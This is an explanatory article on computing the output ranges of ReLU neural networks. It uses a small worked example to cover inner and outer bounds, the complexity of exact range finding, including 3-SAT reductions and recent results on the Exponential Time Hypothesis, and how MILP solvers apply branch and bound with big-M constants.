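# Computing the output range of a neural network: why exact optimisation times out, and the cheaper alternatives

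## What an output range is, with a small network as an example

The output range of a neural network is the interval between the smallest and largest values that one of its outputs takes over a stated set of inputs. It matters most where a network controls something physical. If the output is a throttle command, for example, the range shows whether any admissible sensor reading could push the command past the throttle's rated limit. The direct way to compute the range is to write the network as a list of constraints and have an optimisation solver maximise and then minimise the output. This gives the exact answer for small networks. For larger ones, the solver often reaches its time limit before it finishes, so researchers have developed several faster but less exact methods.

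Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually takes a weighted sum without applying the ReLU. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of linear optimisation applied to neural networks, describes the ReLU as the most commonly used unit of its kind. The range is computed after training, so the weights are constants and only the inputs vary.

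The simplest input set is a box, which gives every input its own lower and upper limit. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It is more general than a box because it can also include a condition such as "the two inputs sum to at most 1". A box is a polyhedron with two inequalities per input.

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced a range-finding tool named Sherlock, stated the problem with a tolerance. Given a network that computes a function F, a polyhedron P of inputs and a number δ > 0, the task is to find an interval [ℓ, u] such that

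- F(x) lies in [ℓ, u] for every x in P, and
- u − δ ≤ max F and min F ≤ ℓ + δ, with both extremes taken over P.

So the interval must contain every output, and neither end may lie more than δ beyond the true minimum or maximum. Dutta and colleagues also require P to be closed and bounded. A ReLU network is continuous, so it attains its maximum at some input in such a set, but on other sets it might have no maximum.

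### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLUs, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

Two cases are enough to work out what it computes.

Suppose first that |x₂| ≤ |x₁|. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have the same sign as x₁ or are zero. If x₁ is positive, all three ReLUs pass their inputs on and the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 2x₁ = 0. If x₁ is negative, all three ReLUs give zero, so the output is also 0.

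Now suppose |x₂| > |x₁|. Exactly one of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is positive, and its value is x₁ + |x₂|. The output is therefore |x₂| + x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁). The last two terms sum to −|x₁| whatever the sign of x₁, so the output is |x₂| − |x₁|.

Both cases fit one formula, y = max(0, |x₂| − |x₁|). The output is never negative, and it cannot exceed |x₂|, which is at most 1. It equals 1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The exact output range is [0, 1].

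With a tolerance of δ = 0.1, the interval [−0.05, 1.08] solves the range problem. [0, 1.3] does not, because its upper end is too far from the true maximum, and [0, 0.95] fails more seriously because it leaves out outputs the network produces. The input set also has to be bounded, because if x₂ could grow without limit, so could y.

The case analysis split the inputs by which ReLUs were on. An input's activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, usually called a linear region. The example has six linear regions.

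| Region of the box | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ < x₂ < x₁ | on | on | on | 0 |
| 0 < x₁ < x₂ | on | off | on | x₂ − x₁ |
| −x₂ < x₁ < 0 | on | off | off | x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ < x₂ < −x₁ | off | off | off | 0 |
| x₂ < x₁ < 0 | off | on | off | x₁ − x₂ |
| 0 < x₁ < −x₂ | off | on | on | −x₁ − x₂ |

Three ReLUs with two states each allow 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns, so two are missing. In both, the first two ReLUs agree and the third differs. No input can produce these patterns, because x₁ is the average of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the average of two numbers with the same sign also has that sign.

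The geometry gives the same count. Each ReLU switches along a line in the plane of inputs, and here all three lines pass through the origin and cut the box into six wedges. Huchette and colleagues work through a layer of three ReLUs whose lines do not all meet at one point. That layer has seven regions, the most that three lines can make. The seventh is the triangle between the lines, which disappears when all three meet at one point.

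The regions also offer a way to find the range exactly, because a linear formula on a polyhedron with corners takes its largest value at one of them. The second region in the table is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where y is 0, 1 and 0. Doing the same for the other five regions and keeping the largest value gives the maximum of 1. But a larger network can have too many regions to check. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) gives a general upper limit of 2ⁿ patterns for n hidden units, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that trained networks typically stay below the theoretical limits, but Huchette and colleagues still regard inspecting every region as prohibitive.

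### Reached values and proved limits

When the exact range cannot be computed, it can be approximated by an outer bound or an inner bound. An outer bound is an interval proved to contain the whole output range, though it may be too wide. An inner bound runs from the smallest to the largest output the network has produced on the inputs tried, so it may miss part of the range.

Bounding each ReLU separately gives a crude outer bound for the example. On the box, each of the first two ReLUs outputs between 0 and 2, and the third between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. The interval [−2, 4] is correct but six times as wide as necessary, because it allows the three ReLUs to take their extreme values independently even though they share the same two inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025)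 includes a toy network with a milder form of the same problem. Bounding that network layer by layer gives [−56, 32], while exact optimisation gives [−33.0, 18.89].

Running the network on sample inputs gives an inner bound. In the example, a tester might reasonably start with the centre of the box and its four corners. All five points give y = 0, so the inner bound is the single value 0 and the network looks constant. A sixth test at (0, 1) gives y = 1, which extends the inner bound to the full range, [0, 1].

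That last test also shows that it is easier to prove the network reaches 1 than to prove 1 is its maximum. A single input proves that the network reaches 1, and anyone can check it by evaluating three ReLUs. Proving that 1 is the maximum took an argument about every point in the box, using the formula max(0, |x₂| − |x₁|) and the fact that |x₂| is at most 1. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that samples cannot cover the input space because it is effectively infinite. Reasoning about all inputs is the computationally demanding part, and for ReLU networks in general the underlying decision problem is NP-hard.

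Together, the two kinds of bound can certify an answer that neither can certify alone. If some input produces the value a, and a proof shows that no output exceeds U, then the true maximum lies between a and U. Once U − a is at most δ, the range problem is solved for the upper end, even if the exact maximum is unknown. Dutta and colleagues prove their algorithm correct in this way.

Which bound a user needs depends on how serious an error would be. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) concerns networks that compute on encrypted data, where the encryption allows only polynomials. Designers therefore replace each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate on a chosen interval, for example [−3, 3], and diverges rapidly outside it. If they choose the interval from values observed on sample data, they rely on an inner bound, and an input outside the interval can ruin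 the whole computation. Verification methods that supply an outer bound remove that risk.

The same distinction underlies two standard terms for verification methods. Suppose the question is whether y stays at or below some limit for every input in the box. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if it answers "holds" only when the property holds. They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property fails. The outer bound [−2, 4] proves that y never exceeds 5. In fact y never exceeds 2 either, but the bound cannot prove this because 4 is greater than 2. A method that relies only on this bound must answer "unknown" or wrongly answer "violated", so it is sound but incomplete. An inner bound can disprove a claim of this kind but cannot prove one. The point (0, 1) refutes the claim that y stays below 0.9, but no number of such points could establish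 that y stays below 1.1.

### What people use ranges for

Controllers are the clearest example of why the output range matters. Dutta and colleagues note that an out-of-range command can lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rating. Karg and Lucia checked whether a controller stays within its limits by maximising the command in the direction of each limit, over all the states they considered. If no maximum passes its limit, the controller respects every limit in those states.

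Karg and Lucia also show that simple upper and lower limits can be enforced without any analysis, by adding two layers that clip the output and leave every permitted command unchanged. Range analysis is still useful because a clipped command can steer the system somewhere dangerous. Karg and Lucia therefore add the equations of the controlled system to the optimisation problem and bound the states the system can reach after several steps. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verification tool, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do the same with outer bounds, enclosing every possible next state in a box and repeating the calculation from that box.

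The ACAS Xu networks, a common test case, are a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. According to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), each of the 45 networks has five inputs describing an encounter with another aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The benchmark's first property, as listed in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019), only limits the range of one output. When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500.

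Solvers also use ranges internally. The input to a hidden ReLU is an output of the smaller network that ends at that unit, so it has a range. A standard encoding for optimisation solvers gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1, together with constants at least as large as the values they bound. Dutta, Jha and colleagues get such a constant from quick interval estimates in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, a later version of their work. Loose constants are valid but slow the solver down, according to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025). If a ReLU's input provably keeps one sign over the whole input set, the unit is stable and needs no 0-or-1 variable.

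In the running example, all three ReLUs are unstable because their inputs range over [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. On the smaller box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, all three stay on, so y is 0 throughout and no search is needed. An exact computation of one output range therefore usually begins with rough outer bounds on the ranges of many ReLU inputs.

### Comparing two outputs

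A classifier has one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. It is robust around an image if the same class wins for every small change to the image. In their 2017 paper, Dutta and colleagues propose testing this by computing the range of each score and combining the ranges into a box of score vectors. They treat a class as possible if and only if the box contains a vector in which that class wins. The box does contain such a vector for every class that can win, but it may also contain one for a class that cannot.

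Even exact ranges for each output may not show which output is larger, because they don't record which values occur together. We can add a second output z = y + 0.5 to the running example, which needs only a different constant in the last layer. The exact range of y is [0, 1] and that of z is [0.5, 1.5]. These ranges overlap, and the box they form contains the pair y = 1, z = 0.5, in which y is larger. The network never produces that pair, because z exceeds y by 0.5 at every input.

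The remedy is to bound the difference between class scores. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a continuous classifier gives class t the highest score, with no ties, throughout a closed box of inputs exactly when, for every other class, the maximum of that class's score minus t's score over the box is below zero. Huchette and colleagues set up the same optimisation and note that the solver can stop once it has determined the sign of the maximum.

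The difference is no harder to bound than a single score. Both scores are weighted sums of the same last hidden layer, so subtracting their weights and constants gives a new output layer whose value is the difference. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also uses this step. For y − z the weights cancel, so the difference is always −0.5. Subtracting the separate exact ranges gives y − z ≤ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which doesn't establish which score is higher. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) also derives a tighter bound by merging the comparison into the last layer than by bounding each score and subtracting.

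Merging does not fix looseness that arises in earlier layers. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a small two-class network on the box [−1, 1]². The losing score minus the winning score has a maximum of −0.3, so the network is robust, but layer-by-layer interval bounds give an upper bound of 0.6, which is too loose to prove it.

More complicated comparisons also reduce to one output. The second ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest of the five scores, which involves a maximum over the other four. Liu and colleagues note that max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so a few extra ReLUs can compute that maximum inside the network. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), any common verification question can be rewritten as whether a network's single output can be positive.

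## Why exact ranges are hard to compute in principle

Exact output ranges are hard to compute because a simpler question about the output is already hard. A threshold query is the yes-or-no question of whether the output is at least t for some input in the input set. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate checkable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

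For a threshold query, an activation pattern can serve as the certificate. Finding the largest output for a fixed pattern means maximising a linear formula over a polyhedron. This is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Suppose the question is whether the example network from the first section can reach 0.9, and someone proposes the pattern on, off, on. The output is then x₂ − x₁, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and the limits of the box. The maximum is 1, at (0, 1), so the answer is yes.

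Finding the right activation pattern is the hard part. A network without ReLUs has only one pattern, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that standard verification questions about such networks are linear programs.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

Translating one NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT, into threshold queries is enough to show that they are as hard as anything in NP. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause joins up to three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

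The network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The literal "xᵢ" has the value xᵢ, and the literal "not xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. The output starts from the constant m and loses two kinds of penalty:

- each clause subtracts ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), and
- each variable subtracts xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

When every input is 0 or 1, a clause with at least one true literal has a sum of at least 1 and subtracts nothing, while a false clause subtracts 1. The variable penalty is the distance from xᵢ to the nearest whole number (xᵢ up to one half and 1 − xᵢ beyond it), so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

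Neither penalty is ever negative, so the output cannot exceed m, and it equals m if and only if every penalty is zero. The penalties are all zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal, which means the inputs are a satisfying assignment. The maximum is therefore m exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the threshold query with t = m decides 3-SAT.

The translation is quick, and the network needs only one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, because xᵢ is never negative and so equals ReLU(xᵢ). *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses the same clause unit in a version with several outputs.

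Take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). Its network has eight ReLUs and computes

y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) − Σᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)).

| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First clause subtracts | Second clause subtracts | Variables subtract | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, 0, 0) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
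| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 1½ | ½ |

The first row is a satisfying assignment and reaches the maximum of 2. The last row, the midpoint, shows why the variable penalties are necessary. Every three-literal clause sums to 1½ there, so without the penalties the midpoint would score m for any formula made of such clauses, even an unsatisfiable one.

The clauses "x₁" and "not x₁" contradict each other. Their penalties, 1 − x₁ and x₁, always sum to 1, so y = 1 − min(x₁, 1 − x₁) and its maximum is 1 instead of 2.

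The maximum drops by at least 1 for every unsatisfiable formula in which no clause repeats a variable. Rounding an input to the nearest assignment moves each xᵢ by some distance δᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rounded assignment makes some clause false. Each literal in that clause rounds to 0, so its value before rounding was the δ of its variable. The clause therefore subtracts at least 1 minus the sum of those δs. The variable penalties subtract at least the same sum, so the total loss is at least 1. The maximum is therefore m for a satisfiable formula and at most m − 1 for an unsatisfiable one. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) reports the same separation for its network.

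### From yes-or-no answers to the exact maximum

A "yes" to a threshold query comes with a witness, an input whose output is at least t. Certifying an upper bound means showing that no witness exists. Problems like this one, whose "no" answers have short certificates, form the class co-NP, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves that several such questions about ReLU networks are co-NP-complete. Unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true upper bounds have no short proof.

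A moderate number of queries is enough to find the exact maximum. With rational weights and limits, the maximum is a fraction, because it occurs at a corner of a linear region. The length of its denominator is at most polynomial in the length of the network's description. Two different fractions with denominators up to D differ by at least 1/D², so repeated halving can stop once the remaining interval is that short. If D is 2⁵⁰, a search that starts from an interval of width 6, such as the crude bound [−2, 4] for the example, needs 103 queries.

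A polynomial-time algorithm for threshold queries would therefore give one for exact maxima. The reverse also holds, because once the maximum is known, it can be compared with t. In this sense the two problems are equally hard in the worst case, so worst-case complexity does not explain why a solver may answer threshold queries much faster than it finds maxima.

### Counting the cases

An exact method could try every activation pattern, but far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of 300 ReLUs may actually occur. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, the number of regions is at most

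C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With three ReLUs and two inputs, this gives the limit of seven from the first section. For 300 ReLUs in one layer, the limit is 45,151 regions with two inputs and about 20 billion with five. For a fixed number of inputs the count grows only polynomially with n, roughly as nᵈ.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this count to deeper networks. Its algorithm goes through the network layer by layer, splitting each region found so far along the boundaries of the next layer's ReLUs and discarding pieces with no interior. It then solves one linear program per final region to find the maximum. With h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the running time is nʰᵈ times a polynomial.

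The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Each layer can split a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers give an upper limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. This is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰, but still far too many to list.

The 3-SAT construction adds an input for every variable, so it is consistent with the polynomial count for one hidden layer, but it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy. The running time nᵈ is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. A better algorithm would take f(d) times a fixed power of the input length, so that d affects only the first factor. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. One example, for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, is checking whether two different input points ever give the same output, which takes (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial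 in the input length. For five inputs the first factor is 7,776, however many ReLUs there are.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output can be positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. This settles a problem posed as open in 2025. It makes the decision at least as hard as finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, which researchers believe is not fixed-parameter tractable. Threshold queries are therefore unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

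The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour, all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node of that colour. The nodes are numbered with a Sidon set, in which all pairwise sums are different, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes. The network can then produce a higher output for pairs that share an edge. Its maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not, so for five colours it is either 15 or at most 14.

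Froese and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers can grow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates how one number can encode a whole truth assignment, using base-4 digits with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. When inputs are restricted to numbers of this form, the paper's network outputs 0 exactly when the encoded assignment satisfies the formula.

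### Approximate answers and noisy weights

Even an approximate maximum is hard to compute. Changing the constant in the 3-SAT network from m to 1 makes the maximum 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it isn't. A fast method that always found an input reaching at least a hundredth of any positive maximum would therefore solve 3-SAT, because it would find a positive output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

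Allowing a tolerance δ does not remove this hardness. In the original network, an upper end within δ < 1 of the true maximum is at least m if the formula is satisfiable and below m otherwise, so computing it also decides 3-SAT. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 extends the argument to any δ below 1,000.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard when random noise is added to every weight and constant. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on the precisely chosen weights of these artificial networks. The proof uses a related one-layer network with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that any single assignment can satisfy.

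The noise would erase a gap of 1, because its combined effect grows with the size of the network. Soltanalian therefore starts from the stronger known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish fully satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than nine-tenths of the clauses. The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m, and a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. Both this margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to m. With noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1, the answer to the query changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

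Soltanalian also checked the formula for the maximum on 18 random instances with 72 to 188 ReLUs, and it matched an exact solver's results up to rounding error. The theorem still starts from a worst-case network and adds noise to it, and Soltanalian does not claim that the maximum is hard to compute for typical trained networks.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it does not establish how much time is needed. Researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Froese and colleagues used it to argue that listing the regions is essentially optimal, because the exponent in any exact algorithm's running time would have to grow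 in proportion to d.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to a polynomial factor (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes it. Both results have machine-checked proofs.

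Threshold queries are still NP-hard, because the reduction from 3-SAT does not use the refuted hypothesis. The W[1]-hardness proof also still holds. The claim that region listing is essentially optimal did rely on the hypothesis, so it has lost its support, though it may still be true.

Other assumptions can replace part of what was lost. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes how these assumptions are related. The assumption that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable still rules out running times of f(d) times a fixed power of the input length, but it does not show that the exponent must grow in proportion to d. A newer hypothesis about finding connected groups of nodes in a square grid would restore that stronger bound for the graph problem, and therefore for Froese and colleagues' networks, which have one input per colour.

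An older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, gives almost the same limit as before in terms of the number of ReLUs, N. It rules out only savings of a fixed power in the exponent. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to this hypothesis, and the paper's theorem applies to the 3-SAT network above because N is proportional to the size of the formula. Under the hypothesis, no exact algorithm runs in time 2^(N^0.99), even allowing a polynomial factor, but 2^(N/log N) remains possible.

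Some of the old limits have turned out to be wrong. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm for a graph problem with a running time that the Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out. The algorithm required a new translation into 3-SAT, because the speed-up survives only if the translated formula stays small. Fortnow notes that the travelling salesman problem does not get faster because its known translations into 3-SAT add too many variables. The same is probably true of threshold queries, since expressing a network's weighted sums as clauses also takes many extra variables.

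None of this speeds up a solver today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the search methods in practical 3-SAT solvers. It was still unknown in December 2026 whether P equals NP, meaning whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

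### Hard problems with easy instances

Computing the exact range is NP-hard, so no exact algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP. An algorithm may still be fast on most of the networks people build. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow makes the same point about 3-SAT, arguing that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

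Changing a single clause can change whether a formula is satisfiable. With three variables there are eight possible three-literal clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. A formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Setting every variable to false makes only (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) false, so replacing that clause with a second copy of one of the others makes the formula satisfiable.

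Both formulas give networks with three inputs and 14 ReLUs. Neither network's output can exceed 8, because no penalty is negative. In the satisfiable case, testing the input (0, 0, 0) gives 8, which proves that 8 is the maximum without any search. In the unsatisfiable case, the maximum is 7, so no test can reach the bound of 8. The solver has to prove that no input gives an output above 7, which generally means splitting the inputs or the ReLUs into cases. The number of unstable ReLUs, a common predictor of running time, doesn't distinguish the two networks, because both have 11.

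## How a solver maximises a network's output, and where the time goes

An optimisation solver finds a network's exact maximum by dividing the inputs into cases and ruling out most of them in bulk. It works on a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. A network's weighted sums are already linear, but each unstable ReLU adds a variable that must be 0 or 1, and these variables make the problem hard.

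### Writing a ReLU as constraints

Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output. Let l and u be numbers such that z stays between l and u on the whole input set, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable b, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·b
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If b = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 forces h = 0. In each case the other upper bound on h has no effect, because z always lies between l and u. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves that these constraints describe the ReLU exactly.

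The numbers u and −l are the big-M constants, which switch an inequality on or off. They are valid only if they are at least as large as the values they bound. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) uses a single constant M for both sides, so M must be at least as large as the larger of u and −l.

The running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁), becomes a program with eight variables: two inputs, three ReLU outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, and three 0-or-1 variables. The objective is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃.

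A solver starts with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Here the relaxation lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The output h can then lie anywhere between max(0, z) and the line h = u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, x₁ + x₂ ranges over [−2, 2], so when x₁ + x₂ = 0 the relaxation lets the first ReLU output anything from 0 to 1, although its real output is 0. Tjeng and colleagues point out that no linear relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter if only the bounds l and u on z are known.

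### Branch and bound on the example

The maximum of a relaxation may be too high but never too low. Branch and bound uses this to discard whole groups of inputs at once. Each case in the search is called a node, and the solver treats it as follows:

1. Solve the relaxation for that case.
2. Run the real network on the input that the relaxation chose. The best real output so far is the incumbent.
3. If the relaxed maximum is no higher than the incumbent, discard the case. This is called pruning.
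4. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the case in two, with that ReLU on in one half and off in the other.

The proven bound is the highest relaxed maximum among the open cases, or the incumbent if no open case can beat it. No output can exceed this bound. The gap is the proven bound minus the incumbent, and a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is the maximum.

At the first node, the relaxation allows h₁ up to 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and h₂ up to 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2. These bounds sum to 2 + x₁. Since h₃ is at least max(0, x₁), the objective is at most 2 − |x₁|, which reaches 2 when x₁ = 0. Many linear programming methods return a corner of the relaxed problem, which here means (0, 1) or (0, −1). At (0, 1), the first two ReLUs output 1½ and ½ in the relaxation but 1 and 0 in the real network. The incumbent is therefore 1, the proven bound is 2, and the gap is 1.

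The solver splits on the sign of x₁. When x₁ ≥ 0, the third ReLU is on and h₃ = x₁. The split also narrows the ranges of the other two ReLU inputs from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2]. With these limits the objective is at most 4/3 − 2x₁/3, so the relaxed maximum falls to 4/3. The half with x₁ ≤ 0 has the same relaxed maximum. Both maxima still exceed the incumbent, so the solver splits each half again, on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

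| Node | Case | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Relaxed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole box | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 2 |
| 2 | x₁ ≥ 0 | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | 4/3 |
| 3 | x₁ ≤ 0 | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] | 4/3 |
| 4 | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | 1 |
| 5 | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | [−1, 0] | [0, 2] | 1 |
| 6 | x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | [0, 1] | [−2, 0] | 1 |
| 7 | x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | [−2, 0] | [−2, 1] | 1 |

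None of the last four cases can beat the incumbent, so the solver prunes them all and certifies the maximum of 1 after seven nodes. It had found this answer at the first node and needed the other six only to prove it. The proven bound moved in jumps, staying at 4/3 from the third node until the seventh, because a single unfinished case is enough to keep it there.

The minimum takes less computation. Minimising the first relaxation gives a lower bound of −1. Splitting on the sign of x₁ raises the bound to 0 in both halves. The network outputs 0 at the centre of the box, so the solver has proved after three nodes that the minimum is 0.

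The order of the splits matters too. If the solver splits on x₁ + x₂ first, the bound drops to 3/2 in both halves, and splitting each half on x₁ − x₂ finishes the search. This also takes seven nodes, but it works even if the solver never updates the ranges. The third ReLU needs no split because its weight in the objective is negative, so maximising y pushes h₃ down to the lower edge of the relaxation, which is the true ReLU. Cheng and colleagues give priority to ReLUs in early layers because their states affect all later layers, but that rule cannot choose between ReLUs in the same layer.

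### What loose constants cost

The solver got an upper bound of 4/3 at nodes 2 and 3 only because it recomputed the ranges after the split. With the original range of [−2, 2] for both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the bound would have stayed at 2 in both halves. Much larger constants loosen the bound further. If M = 100 for every ReLU, the relaxation allows each of the first two ReLUs to output 50 when its input is 0, and the first upper bound is 100.

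The table below compares four choices of constants with the same order of splits, first on x₁ and then on x₁ + x₂. It applies to a solver that doesn't tighten the constants by itself.

| Constants | First bound | After splitting on x₁ | After splitting on x₁ + x₂ | Nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate l and u, recomputed at each node | 2 | 4/3 | 1 | 7 |
| one symmetric constant per ReLU, recomputed at each node | 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 11 |
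| ranges from the first node, never recomputed | 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 15 |
| M = 100 throughout | 100 | 100 | 50½ | 15 |

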